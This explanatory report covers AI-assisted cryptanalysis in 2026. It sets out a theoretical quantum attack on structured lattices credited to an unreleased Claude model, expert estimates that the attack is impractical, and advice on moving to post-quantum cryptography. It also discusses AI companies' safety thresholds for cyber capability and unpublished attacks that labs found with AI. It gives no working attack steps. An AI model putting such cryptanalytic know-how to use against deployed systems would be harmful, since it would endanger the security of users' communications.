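Such an algorithm can be better in theory and useless in practice. For example, using invented constants, the old method might take 2^(0.3*n*) steps and the new one 2^(20(log₂ *n*)²).

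| *n* | Exponent, old method | Exponent, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 77 | 1,280 |
| 1,024 | 307 | 2,000 |
| 4,096 | 1,229 | 2,880 |
| 8,192 | 2,458 | 3,380 |
| 16,384 | 4,915 | 3,920 |
| 32,768 | 9,830 | 4,500 |

The new method overtakes the old one at about *n* = 12,300, and its advantage grows quickly beyond that. Doubling *n* from 16,384 to 32,768 adds 4,915 bits of strength against the old method but only 580 against the new one.

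The new method is impractical at *n* = 256, the value ML-KEM and ML-DSA use at every security level. They reach higher levels by raising *k*, so (log₂ *n*)² is always 64 and only poly(*k*) changes. If poly(*k*) were *k*², again an invented formula, moving from ML-KEM-512 to ML-KEM-1024 would multiply the new attack's exponent by four. The exponent of an ordinary attack, which depends on the total number of unknowns, would only about double. In that case the new attack would fall further behind as the keys got stronger.

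Users would lose security only if designers increased *n* and expected strength to grow in proportion to it. The result therefore resembles Google's factoring limit and OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT, which also improve on older methods only at sizes nobody uses.

### More than 2^1000 operations

After using AI models to help optimise the attack, members of the review group estimated how many quantum operations it would need against the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44. They concluded that it would need far more than 2^1000, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. They call the scale "galactic", a word theorists use for algorithms that outperform others only on impossibly large inputs. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, gives the minimum as a number with 302 digits, which is 2^1000 written out. A machine doing 10^12 operations a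 second would need more than 10^281 years to perform that many.

The review group's figure counts operations. A machine can perform many operations one after another on the same qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, so the figure does not give the size of the computer. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) treated it as the number of qubits required, at least 2^1000, and pointed out that such a machine would take more atoms than the observable universe contains.

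The group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but it is less clear whether any improvement will reduce the computation needed to break a real key. The Block reports that Justin Drake, a researcher at the cryptocurrency project Ethereum, wrote that "history points to large constants melting". The attack on seven-round AES gives his view some support, since its first version was slightly slower than the attack that it later beat by a factor of several hundred.

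The gap there was less than one bit, however. NIST meant ML-KEM-512 to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, so the exponent would have to fall from well over 1,000 to about 128. In the toy comparison, the invented constant of 20 would have to drop below 1.2 for the new method to win at *n* = 256. Making the program a thousand times faster would remove only ten bits. Getting near 128 would require a substantially better algorithm, and nobody can say how likely that is.

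### Checking an algorithm for a machine that does not exist

Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, said that findings like this are hard to verify because the machines they target do not exist yet, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. Researchers could test Anthropic's July attacks on small keys or a miniature cipher, but they have to check a quantum algorithm mostly by examining its proof.

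Proofs in this area have a poor record. In April 2024 Yilei Chen released a paper claiming to solve LWE in polynomial time on a quantum computer. If correct, it would have been far worse for the standards than Anthropic's result. *A quick post on Chen's algorithm* (Cryptography Engineering, 2024) reports that by 19 April Chen had announced a bug he did not know how to fix, which Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had found independently.

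In August 2026, another claim, Daniel Simon's polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, failed just as quickly. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) explains that Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry proved the algorithm cannot work, however it is analyzed, because it discards information that any successful method would need.

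Anthropic's result is better supported than either of these was. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that the company published proofs of its main claims in Lean, and HeadTopics' *Anthropicが未公開のClaudeで次世代暗号技術の安全性に疑問を投げかける数学的な研究成果を発表* (2026) adds that AI helped write them. A Lean proof is unlikely to contain a mistaken step like the one that invalidated Chen's paper. Three researchers who had read the main paper also told NPR that the attack works in theory.

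Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement in Lean describes an algorithm that a quantum computer could run, counts its steps correctly, and applies to the intended versions of LWE. This check was easier for the Riemann hypothesis, because specialists had agreed on its formal statement long before anyone proved it. A proof about growth rates also does not establish how much computation an attack needs at *n* = 256. For that, readers depend on Anthropic's tests and the review group's estimate, which the group calls initial. The margin is more than 850 bits, so the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion.

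### Related work and the model's share

Researchers had already found quasi-polynomial quantum algorithms for variants of a related problem, the dihedral coset problem. In the original problem, each sample is a quantum combination of two values, *x* and *x* + *s*, where *x* changes from sample to sample and the secret *s* stays the same. Measuring a sample gives only one of the two values, which reveals nothing about *s*, so the attacker has to combine many samples before measuring.

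Oded Regev showed in 2002 how to turn a lattice problem into this one, but the conversion produces enormous values of *x*, up to about 2^(*n*²). The best general quantum method then has an exponent of about *n*²/log *n*, which is worse than the exponent proportional to *n* for ordinary computers. Bai and colleagues found a much faster algorithm for an extended version of the problem, but it needs a quasi-polynomial number of samples, and the known conversions from LWE supply only a polynomial number.

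*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (November 2026) extends this work to another variant but meets the same obstacle, so it is not an attack on standard LWE either. Anthropic's claim goes further because it covers some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE themselves. One of the reviewers who spoke to NPR found the result theoretically surprising.

The November paper is also a good example of how to report a model's contribution. Its author writes that ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found the main result during a conversation in July, and that one optimisation came from a conversation with GPT-6 Astra on 26 September. The author then verified and simplified the algorithm with help from several models, and takes full responsibility for it.

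Anthropic attributes its own four papers to an internal Claude research model that it has not released, so outsiders cannot test that model on the same problems. The review group assessed the mathematics but did not discuss how the company had obtained it. The group's statement therefore does not show how much people helped, how long the model worked or how often it failed. For HAWK and AES, Anthropic had described the operator's role and put the cost at roughly $100,000 each.

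### How people received it

Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because only such attempts would make us trust it more. He said there was absolutely no reason to panic about banking, and that the attack would matter only if there were quantum computers larger than the Earth. Researchers at Cloudflare agreed in an analysis on 1 December that the attack would need hardware far beyond anything that exists.

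Mert Mumtaz, who runs the blockchain company Helius, called the result a "nothingburger" before he had seen the papers and again afterwards. He was right about the cryptocurrencies people hold today, since neither Bitcoin nor Ethereum uses lattice-based signatures, but their developers are choosing which signatures to use next. Drake took the result as support for relying on hash functions alone, and he wants other blockchains to do the same. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, worried more about systems that calculate on encrypted data, as Gentry's did. He said researchers urgently need an alternative to lattices for these systems, at least as a backup.

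Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA "two of the strongest public key algorithms available", according to Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026). The company also said that the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, and called the result a limited signal that somebody could find further weaknesses. A scheme can be among the best available even as experts become less certain of it, because large quantum computers would certainly break RSA and elliptic curves.

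"Limited" seems fair for this result alone, but looks slightly cautious beside the HAWK attack in July and the separate attacks for ordinary computers that, according to the review group, use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. All three work against structured lattices and appeared within about five months. None of them breaks a standard, but before July their structure had looked harmless at these ranks. Scott Aaronson told NPR that cryptography was in "a period of enormous volatility".

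### Advice for people who use the standards

The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography. An organisation that waits keeps using RSA or elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also left its guidance unchanged. The centre wants organisations to finish planning by 2028, move their high-priority systems by 2031 and complete the change by 2035. For important US federal systems, the deadlines are the end of 2030 for key establishment and the end of 2031 for signatures.

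The group also tells users to choose the highest security level that each application can support. This makes sense against the new attack too, because a higher level means a larger *k*. It also recommends hybrids, which combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both. Adding the 64-byte elliptic-curve exchange to ML-KEM adds almost no overhead and protects users if somebody breaks ML-KEM on an ordinary computer. It doesn't protect them against a quantum attack on lattices, because the same quantum computer could break the elliptic curve. Protection against that attack requires combining ML-KEM with another post-quantum scheme.

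Some alternatives already exist. NIST has chosen HQC, which uses different mathematics, as a backup for establishing keys. NIST's signature standard SLH-DSA relies on hash functions. The review group wants NIST and other bodies to standardise more schemes with different foundations, even if they are less efficient.

It also advises designers to make each scheme easy to replace. This can be difficult. QuSecure, a security company, told MeriTalk that organisations may have to update many separate implementations when applications and devices each come with their own cryptography. Replacing a scheme also cannot protect messages that an attacker has already recorded. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the hardware-wallet maker Ledger, said in CryptoPotato's *Anthropic’s Quantum Algorithm Sparks Encryption Fears, But Is There Any Real Threat?* that organisations that have switched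 are protected today, but it is uncertain whether someone could decrypt their data decades from now. A hospital or an intelligence agency has more reason than a shop to pay for a second scheme now.

### A request to report failures

The review group asked AI laboratories to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Failure counts in pure mathematics mainly show how often a model succeeds, but in cryptanalysis they also help people choose ciphers, because confidence in a scheme comes from competent people having tried and failed to break it. Laboratories now run some of the most intensive attempts, and if they publish only successes, users learn nothing about the schemes that survived.

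Effort is the most important part of the request. Claude gave up quickly in its early runs on AES, so those runs were little evidence that the cipher is secure. Anthropic's statement that it found no better attack on unstructured lattices is much stronger evidence if the model spent as long on them as on the structured ones.

A laboratory also has reasons to hesitate. A list of promising but unfinished approaches could help an attacker with a better model, and it would show competitors where the laboratory had been looking. But the laboratory could name the schemes and the computing time without describing its unfinished ideas, and that would be more information than users usually have.

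### Two weeks of private review

Anthropic shared drafts with several members of the review group and with the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication. It had also sent advance copies of its July results to government and industry partners.

Toby Murray, a professor at the University of Melbourne, criticised the company for letting speculation build during the private review. Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* quotes him as saying "there was much concern, even from informed people". The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that some experts told CNN the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms.

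Researchers normally keep an attack confidential to allow time to repair the system. HAWK's designers used that time to decide on a withdrawal. In November there was nothing to repair, since nobody could run the attack. However, Anthropic could not be sure at first that nobody would extend it to real keys, and two weeks is a short time to test that. The review also let outside cryptographers publish a cost estimate and advice on the same day as the papers. Without that estimate and advice, banks and governments would have had only Anthropic's word that ML-KEM was safe.

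The finding did not stay secret, though. NPR reports that researchers learned of it after a workshop on lattices at MIT in mid-November, so specialists were hearing about it while everyone else had only rumours, including the one about RSA. The drafts may not have been shared widely within government either. MeriTalk reports that hours before the release, two members of Congress, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked Anthropic, OpenAI and several federal agencies for a classified briefing on whether AI could break encryption. Bill Wright, who handles government affairs for the data-storage company Everpure, said their request pointed to the need for a formal process for evaluating and disclosing weaknesses that researchers find with AI.

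## Whether the gains in cryptography amount to a threshold

The two members of Congress who asked for a briefing in November wanted to know whether AI could break encryption that people use. Others who say AI has crossed a threshold in cryptography often mean something weaker. They may mean that its measured ability has suddenly started to improve faster, that specialists have accepted a model's attack as new research, or that a model has reached a level at which its developer's safety policy requires extra precautions.

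Specialists accepted the HAWK attack as new research in July 2026. The published scores show fast progress, but they are too coarse to show whether the underlying skill jumped. OpenAI has placed a model at the top level of its cyber scale, though that level concerns hacking in general. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a practical attack by an AI on a deployed encryption standard. However, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said on 2 December that AI companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, but did not say what they were.

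### One year of progress

In its July announcement, Anthropic wrote that in just one year language models had gone from being unable to attack "even the most basic ciphers" to finding flaws that experts had missed for years. This understates what models could do at the start of that year. In the 2025 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decrypted most of the ROT13 texts, and the best models beat human experts on multiple-choice questions about cryptography.

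The comparison also mixes very different amounts of effort, from single answers in most of the 2025 tests to 60 hours of work by several agents on HAWK. A 2025 model given the same budget would probably not have found the HAWK attack, but nobody seems to have tested this.

The Claude models' scores on the 49 schemes with published attacks are a fairer comparison. Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of them and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, broke 34, which looks like a jump.

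General measures of AI progress show no such jump. Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks rose in 2026 at close to its earlier pace. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found, however, that performance on its cyber tasks was improving faster than its earlier trend. Those tasks are only indirect evidence about cryptanalysis because they involve hacking rather than inventing attacks on ciphers, but both kinds of work require reading unfamiliar code, writing programs and continuing after failures.

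### Why steady progress can look sudden

CryptanalysisBench counts an attack as a failure even if it recovers most of a key before failing. Suppose an attack has 20 steps, one mistake ruins it, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each step right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 98% | 67% |
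| 99% | 82% |

Raising a model's success rate on each step from 80 to 90 per cent would barely change the score, but raising it from 90 to 98 per cent would turn a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Errors matter less in real attacks, because a model can notice a mistake and try again, but small gains in reliability still add up over a long task. This is consistent with the results for Sonnet 4.5, which could often name the right attack but could not write working code for it.

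*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, argues that scoring rules can make abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow. More than 92 per cent of the reported cases in one large collection of tests used one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by the number of wrong digits, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements.

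Later work found that changing the scoring rules does not remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text in training. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until their prediction error fell below a certain value, even under scoring rules that gave partial credit. A jump in cryptanalysis could therefore be real, but pass-or-fail scores alone cannot show whether it is.

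Cryptography already has a finer scale, the number of bits of security an attack removes. The seven-round AES attack removes almost ten bits by its authors' main count, which is clear progress, but it scores zero on CryptanalysisBench. Testing successive models on the same ciphers with the same budget and recording the bits removed would show whether the skill itself had jumped, but nobody has published such a series.

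A gradual rise in skill can still have sudden consequences. An attacker gains nothing from a program that almost recovers a key, so users may see years of harmless theoretical improvements before an attack becomes practical. Schaeffer's argument is a reason to expect better warning if researchers measure the right thing, but the attack would be no less serious.

### Acceptance by specialists

The claim with the clearest evidence is that AI has produced cryptanalysis that experts regard as new research. Live Science's *AI found a weakness in one of the world's most studied encryption* quotes Thomas Espitau, head of research at PQShield, who has published work on HAWK. He called the attack "one of the most, if not the most significant, cryptanalytic result of the year" and said that Claude had supplied the last piece of a puzzle that researchers had been assembling.

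The withdrawal of HAWK by its designers is stronger evidence that the attack was accepted, because they had good reason to look for a mistake in it and confirmed it. People can disagree about how original the attack was, but it changed the outcome of a standards process, which few cryptanalytic papers do.

Roberta Faux, head of cryptography at the security company Arqit, is less impressed by the comparison with human experts. She told Live Science that perhaps a few dozen people in the world seriously examine a post-quantum candidate. In her view, beating two years of their review "mostly reveals how thin that layer of review is". She also pointed out that the HAWK attack combined existing tools.

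She is probably right about the thin review, but this makes the result more worrying for users. HAWK was one of nine schemes left in a public competition, so it had received more attention than most cryptography gets. If a model can find what those reviewers missed, it can probably find more in schemes that hardly anyone has reviewed.

### Expert work at $100,000 a result

The best reason to think something important has changed is that models may now be able to analyze those little-studied schemes. Neither the person who directed the HAWK work nor the researchers behind the AES attack were experts in the relevant field, and each project cost about $100,000 in computing. Faux thinks the interesting prospect is a model that applies "roughly expert-level analysis at scale" to several thousand ciphers that nobody has had time to examine. Anthropic warns that many ciphers in modern systems have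 received less scrutiny than they deserve, and says it has begun auditing other schemes.

Some neglected ciphers protect important systems. In 2023 the Dutch security company Midnight Blue showed that TEA1, a radio cipher whose owners had kept it secret for decades, reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves about four billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can search quickly. An AI model given the same cipher specification might well have found the flaw.

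At $100,000 each, examining 3,000 ciphers would cost $300 million. A government or a large AI company could pay that, and the actual cost might be much lower because weak ciphers need less work than HAWK. An attacker can also test a practical attack on a weak cipher by running it, so the shortage of expert reviewers would not slow them much.

The first argument against a threshold is that the $100,000 figure may understate the cost of a result. Anthropic chose which results to announce and has not said how many projects failed. If nine out of ten found nothing, the average cost of a result would be about $1 million. The non-experts also had advantages that an outsider with $100,000 could not have bought in July, including an unreleased model, colleagues who understood it well and specialists who could review the drafts.

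The sceptics also stress that none of the published attacks endangers anyone. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports Fortune's interviews with five members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, the panel that assessed the November lattice papers. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell University said that running the new algorithm would take an unrealistic amount of computing resources, and Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan pointed out that Anthropic had found no better attack on the standards themselves.

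This should reassure anyone who fears for their bank account today, but it is a weaker objection to the claim about research ability, because most good cryptanalysis by people is also theoretical, builds on earlier methods and breaks nothing in use. Models can now do publishable work in the field by the standard cryptographers apply to one another. The published evidence does not show how reliably they can do it, or how much it costs when failures are included.

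### Matthew Green's and Scott Aaronson's expectations

Matthew Green expects AI to affect the two main kinds of cryptography differently. Designers deliberately make symmetric ciphers such as AES messy, leaving little structure for an attacker to exploit, and he doubts that extra intelligence alone will quickly overcome this. Public-key schemes need a mathematical problem that is easy in one direction but hard to reverse without the private key. People have found only a handful of suitable problems, and he thinks too few researchers have studied them for anyone to be sure that no better attacks exist.

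Green wrote this in July, and the results since then mostly fit his view. The AES attack was a small improvement on an impractical method, while the HAWK attack and the November algorithm both exploit algebraic structure in public-key schemes. He also considers the timing fortunate, because the world is already replacing its public-key cryptography and can still change which schemes it adopts.

In Green's experience, a model can be a good research partner up to a point and then suddenly become useless. That point has moved noticeably further out within months, and he sees no sign yet of a limit. He rejects the views that the models only imitate understanding and that they are superintelligent.

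Scott Aaronson is more worried. On 25 November he wrote that some of the laboratories' advances would break encryption systems now in use, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026). He said he had several reliable sources but was much less sure what the findings were, and that the story might have changed in the retelling. He later added that what he considered nearly certain was far from a fast way to factor numbers.

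He told AFP that it would be "a miracle" if all of today's cryptography survived AI unscathed, The Standard reported. This prediction is modest because a single broken scheme would make it true, and people were breaking proposed schemes long before language models could help. He made a bolder claim about findings that the laboratories were withholding. The NSA's announcement a week later gave that claim some support, though the agency did not confirm that anyone had broken a system.

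### Safety levels at the AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish policies on which model abilities call for stronger safeguards. None of their 2025 editions makes cryptanalysis a separate trigger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

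Google's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 bases its cyber threshold on how much a model would add to the harm from high-impact attacks. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, Anthropic set no fixed threshold for cyber operations and committed only to keep studying them. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI announced plans in August to rewrite its own, so the 2025 wording is not a reliable guide to what the companies would do now.

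OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical cyber level, and restricted access to the model's full cyber abilities. A model has therefore crossed a threshold in the policy sense. But the Critical level is defined in terms of attacks on real systems, so neither the HAWK attack nor the AES attack would meet it, because HAWK was never deployed and nobody can run the AES attack.

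A model that could recover banks' private keys would presumably cross the threshold, but by then the practical attack would already exist. A company that wanted earlier warning could set a separate trigger for theoretical progress, such as a model finding a new attack on a scheme that a standards body was considering. Meeting that trigger could oblige the company to tell outside cryptographers and tighten security around the model's research.

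The tests in the companies' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, would not have given that warning either. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested cryptography mainly as one category of capture-the-flag exercises. Success in these exercises shows that a model can exploit planted mistakes, but not that it can find a new attack on a serious design.

The US government has its own threshold. Defense One (2026) reports that an executive order in June required national security agencies to create classified tests to decide when an AI system's hacking ability is advanced enough to meet it. The public cannot know whether those tests include cryptanalysis or which models have passed.

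### OpenAI's reported restriction

On 30 November The Information, a technology news site, reported on an internal message from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Chen reportedly warned that a breakthrough against encryption could "melt the internet". According to The Standard, Chen told researchers in the message to stop using OpenAI's models to attack encryption.

According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, the reporter who broke the story later explained that the order restricted OpenAI's cryptography research but did not end it. The company reportedly barred staff from asking the models cryptography questions or using them for their own open-ended research, and limited the remaining work to people who needed to know about it. Lattice cryptography was one of the restricted areas. OpenAI has neither confirmed the report nor released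 the message.

Chen compared the danger with PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of the web. Researchers had used AI models to find them, and some organisations took their websites offline as attackers tried to exploit the flaws. PHP's developers issued emergency patches on 21 October. A flaw in a widely used encryption algorithm could be worse, because organisations would need to replace the algorithm, and every system that communicates with theirs would have to support the replacement.

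The message is weak evidence that OpenAI had broken anything. A cautious company might restrict such work because Anthropic's models had done well at it, or because a careless experiment could produce something dangerous. If the report is accurate, though, a senior researcher with access to the strongest models thought a serious break was plausible. According to thezvi, Chen also rejected a hoax on 4 December about a proof that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can.

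The restriction also has drawbacks. Another group may find the same weakness first, perhaps with an open model that anyone can run. Outside researchers learn less about which schemes can withstand attack if the strongest models never try to break them. A small team with good security and a duty to report its results would still do the tests while avoiding much of the danger, and OpenAI's need-to-know rule may be a similar arrangement.

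### Discoveries that nobody has published

The most important evidence about deployed systems is also the hardest to judge. In its advisory of 2 December, the NSA called the new discoveries, together with advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA and two other US bodies also said in a joint statement that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, because a discovery can threaten information that must stay secret for 20 years without letting anyone read today's messages, and can seriously affect a few systems without affecting most.

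IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026) points out that the joint statement did not name the affected algorithms or say that RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography had been broken. Some reports linked the statement to the lattice papers Anthropic had released two days earlier. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, writes that their release contributed to the statement.

That explanation seems incomplete. The NSA told people to move quickly to post-quantum standards, the most important of which use lattices, and a new weakness in lattices would be an odd reason to give that advice. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing on something that was "a big deal" and separate from Anthropic's papers. IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* reports that he advised people to treat anything relying on RSA or elliptic curves as affected.

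Attention then turned to P-256, an elliptic curve. Each user chooses a secret number *k* and publishes the point reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself *k* times. The curve has about 2^256 points, and the best known general attack finds *k* in roughly the square root of that number of steps, 2^128. If an AI had found a way to cut this by a factor of 2^30, the result would be remarkable, but the remaining 2^98 steps would still take about ten billion years at 10^12 steps a second. At the same rate, an attack of 2^64 steps would take seven months. The public statements do not indicate how many steps the discovery would save, or even whether it concerns P-256.

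CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that several cryptographers, including Alfred Menezes and Filippo Valsorda, named P-256, a curve the NSA dropped from its recommendations in 2015, as a likely candidate. Google and Mozilla then announced that their browsers would move away from it. After 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning when a website uses a certificate made with P-256.

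Certificates let a browser check that it has reached the genuine site. Slightly more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key. Someone who recovered the matching private key could impersonate the site, and recovering the private key of a company that issues certificates could expose millions of sites.

The browser makers' decisions do not confirm a break. Mozilla said it had no inside information about the discoveries, so it may have been reacting to the same clues as everyone else. Nadim Kobeissi saw no sign that either company believed a practical attack existed. Google's deadline of more than three months supports his view somewhat, although replacing half the web's certificates would take time even in an emergency.

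AI may therefore have helped find an attack on a deployed standard, but the public evidence does not establish that it did. The Financial Times named OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies behind the discoveries. If the two companies and the government name the affected algorithm and publish the estimated number of operations once users have had time to switch to another algorithm, outsiders will be able to judge whether the finding was a practical attack or a theoretical one.

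### What governments advise

The NSA addressed its advice to people who own, operate or supply US national security systems, which include weapons controls and networks with classified data. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the agency asked them to find out where they use public-key cryptography, write post-quantum requirements into purchases, and prioritize the signatures that protect firmware, the basic software built into a device. It also told them to isolate and monitor systems they cannot fix immediately.

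The advice assumes that adversaries are storing encrypted messages to read later and that equipment bought today will stay in use for many years. Both assumptions are reasonable for the military. New purchases for military systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, and an executive order had already moved the federal deadline for full adoption from 2035 to 2030. A small shop whose records lose their value within months has less reason to hurry.

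Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) also recommended a quick and consistent move to quantum-safe cryptography. Rinke (2026), in *BSI fordert raschen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, reports that the agency saw no immediate large-scale threat to the methods in standard use, but its president, Claudia Plattner, said it could not reliably rule out a threat in the foreseeable future. The agency expects that rapid AI progress could require planners to shorten timetables based on quantum computers.

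The BSI thus bases its advice on uncertainty about what models will do next, rather than on a specific attack. This is sensible when preparation takes years, but only a proof could show that an algorithm is safe from every future attack, so this reasoning doesn't set a deadline for completing preparations. For organisations still using RSA, the BSI recommends keys of at least 3,000 bits, according to ap Verlag's *Knackt KI die E-Mail-Verschlüsselung?*, and it advises combining post-quantum methods with older ones.

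The UK's National Cyber Security Centre kept its existing timetable after the lattice papers. It said that turning them into a practical attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer", according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. That estimate assumes that nobody will greatly improve the algorithm.

After the NSA's warning, the tone of Britain's NCSC became more urgent, but its dates did not change. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, told organisations with valuable data, critical systems or complicated technical dependencies to finish their highest-priority work by 1 January 2031. He advised most others to take a measured approach. The timetable assumes that no practical attack on RSA or elliptic curves will arrive much before then. Cloudflare has moved its own target from 2029 to 2027, evidently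 to leave a larger margin.

According to Cloudflare figures reported by IBTimes UK, 73 per cent of browser connections to the company's network already use post-quantum encryption, but they still rely on older certificates to confirm who is at the other end. Encryption had to come first because an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them later. A forged certificate is useful only while browsers still accept it, so websites could safely replace the older certificates later, provided that nobody found a quick attack on the signatures in them first.

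All three governments' advice also depends on the lattice standards remaining secure for longer than the systems they replace. They probably will, since the new lattice attack is far from practical, but this dependence makes the BSI's recommendation to combine methods more valuable. The choice of the second method matters, because a connection protected by ML-KEM and an elliptic curve would depend on ML-KEM alone if the unpublished discovery turned out to be a practical attack on that curve.
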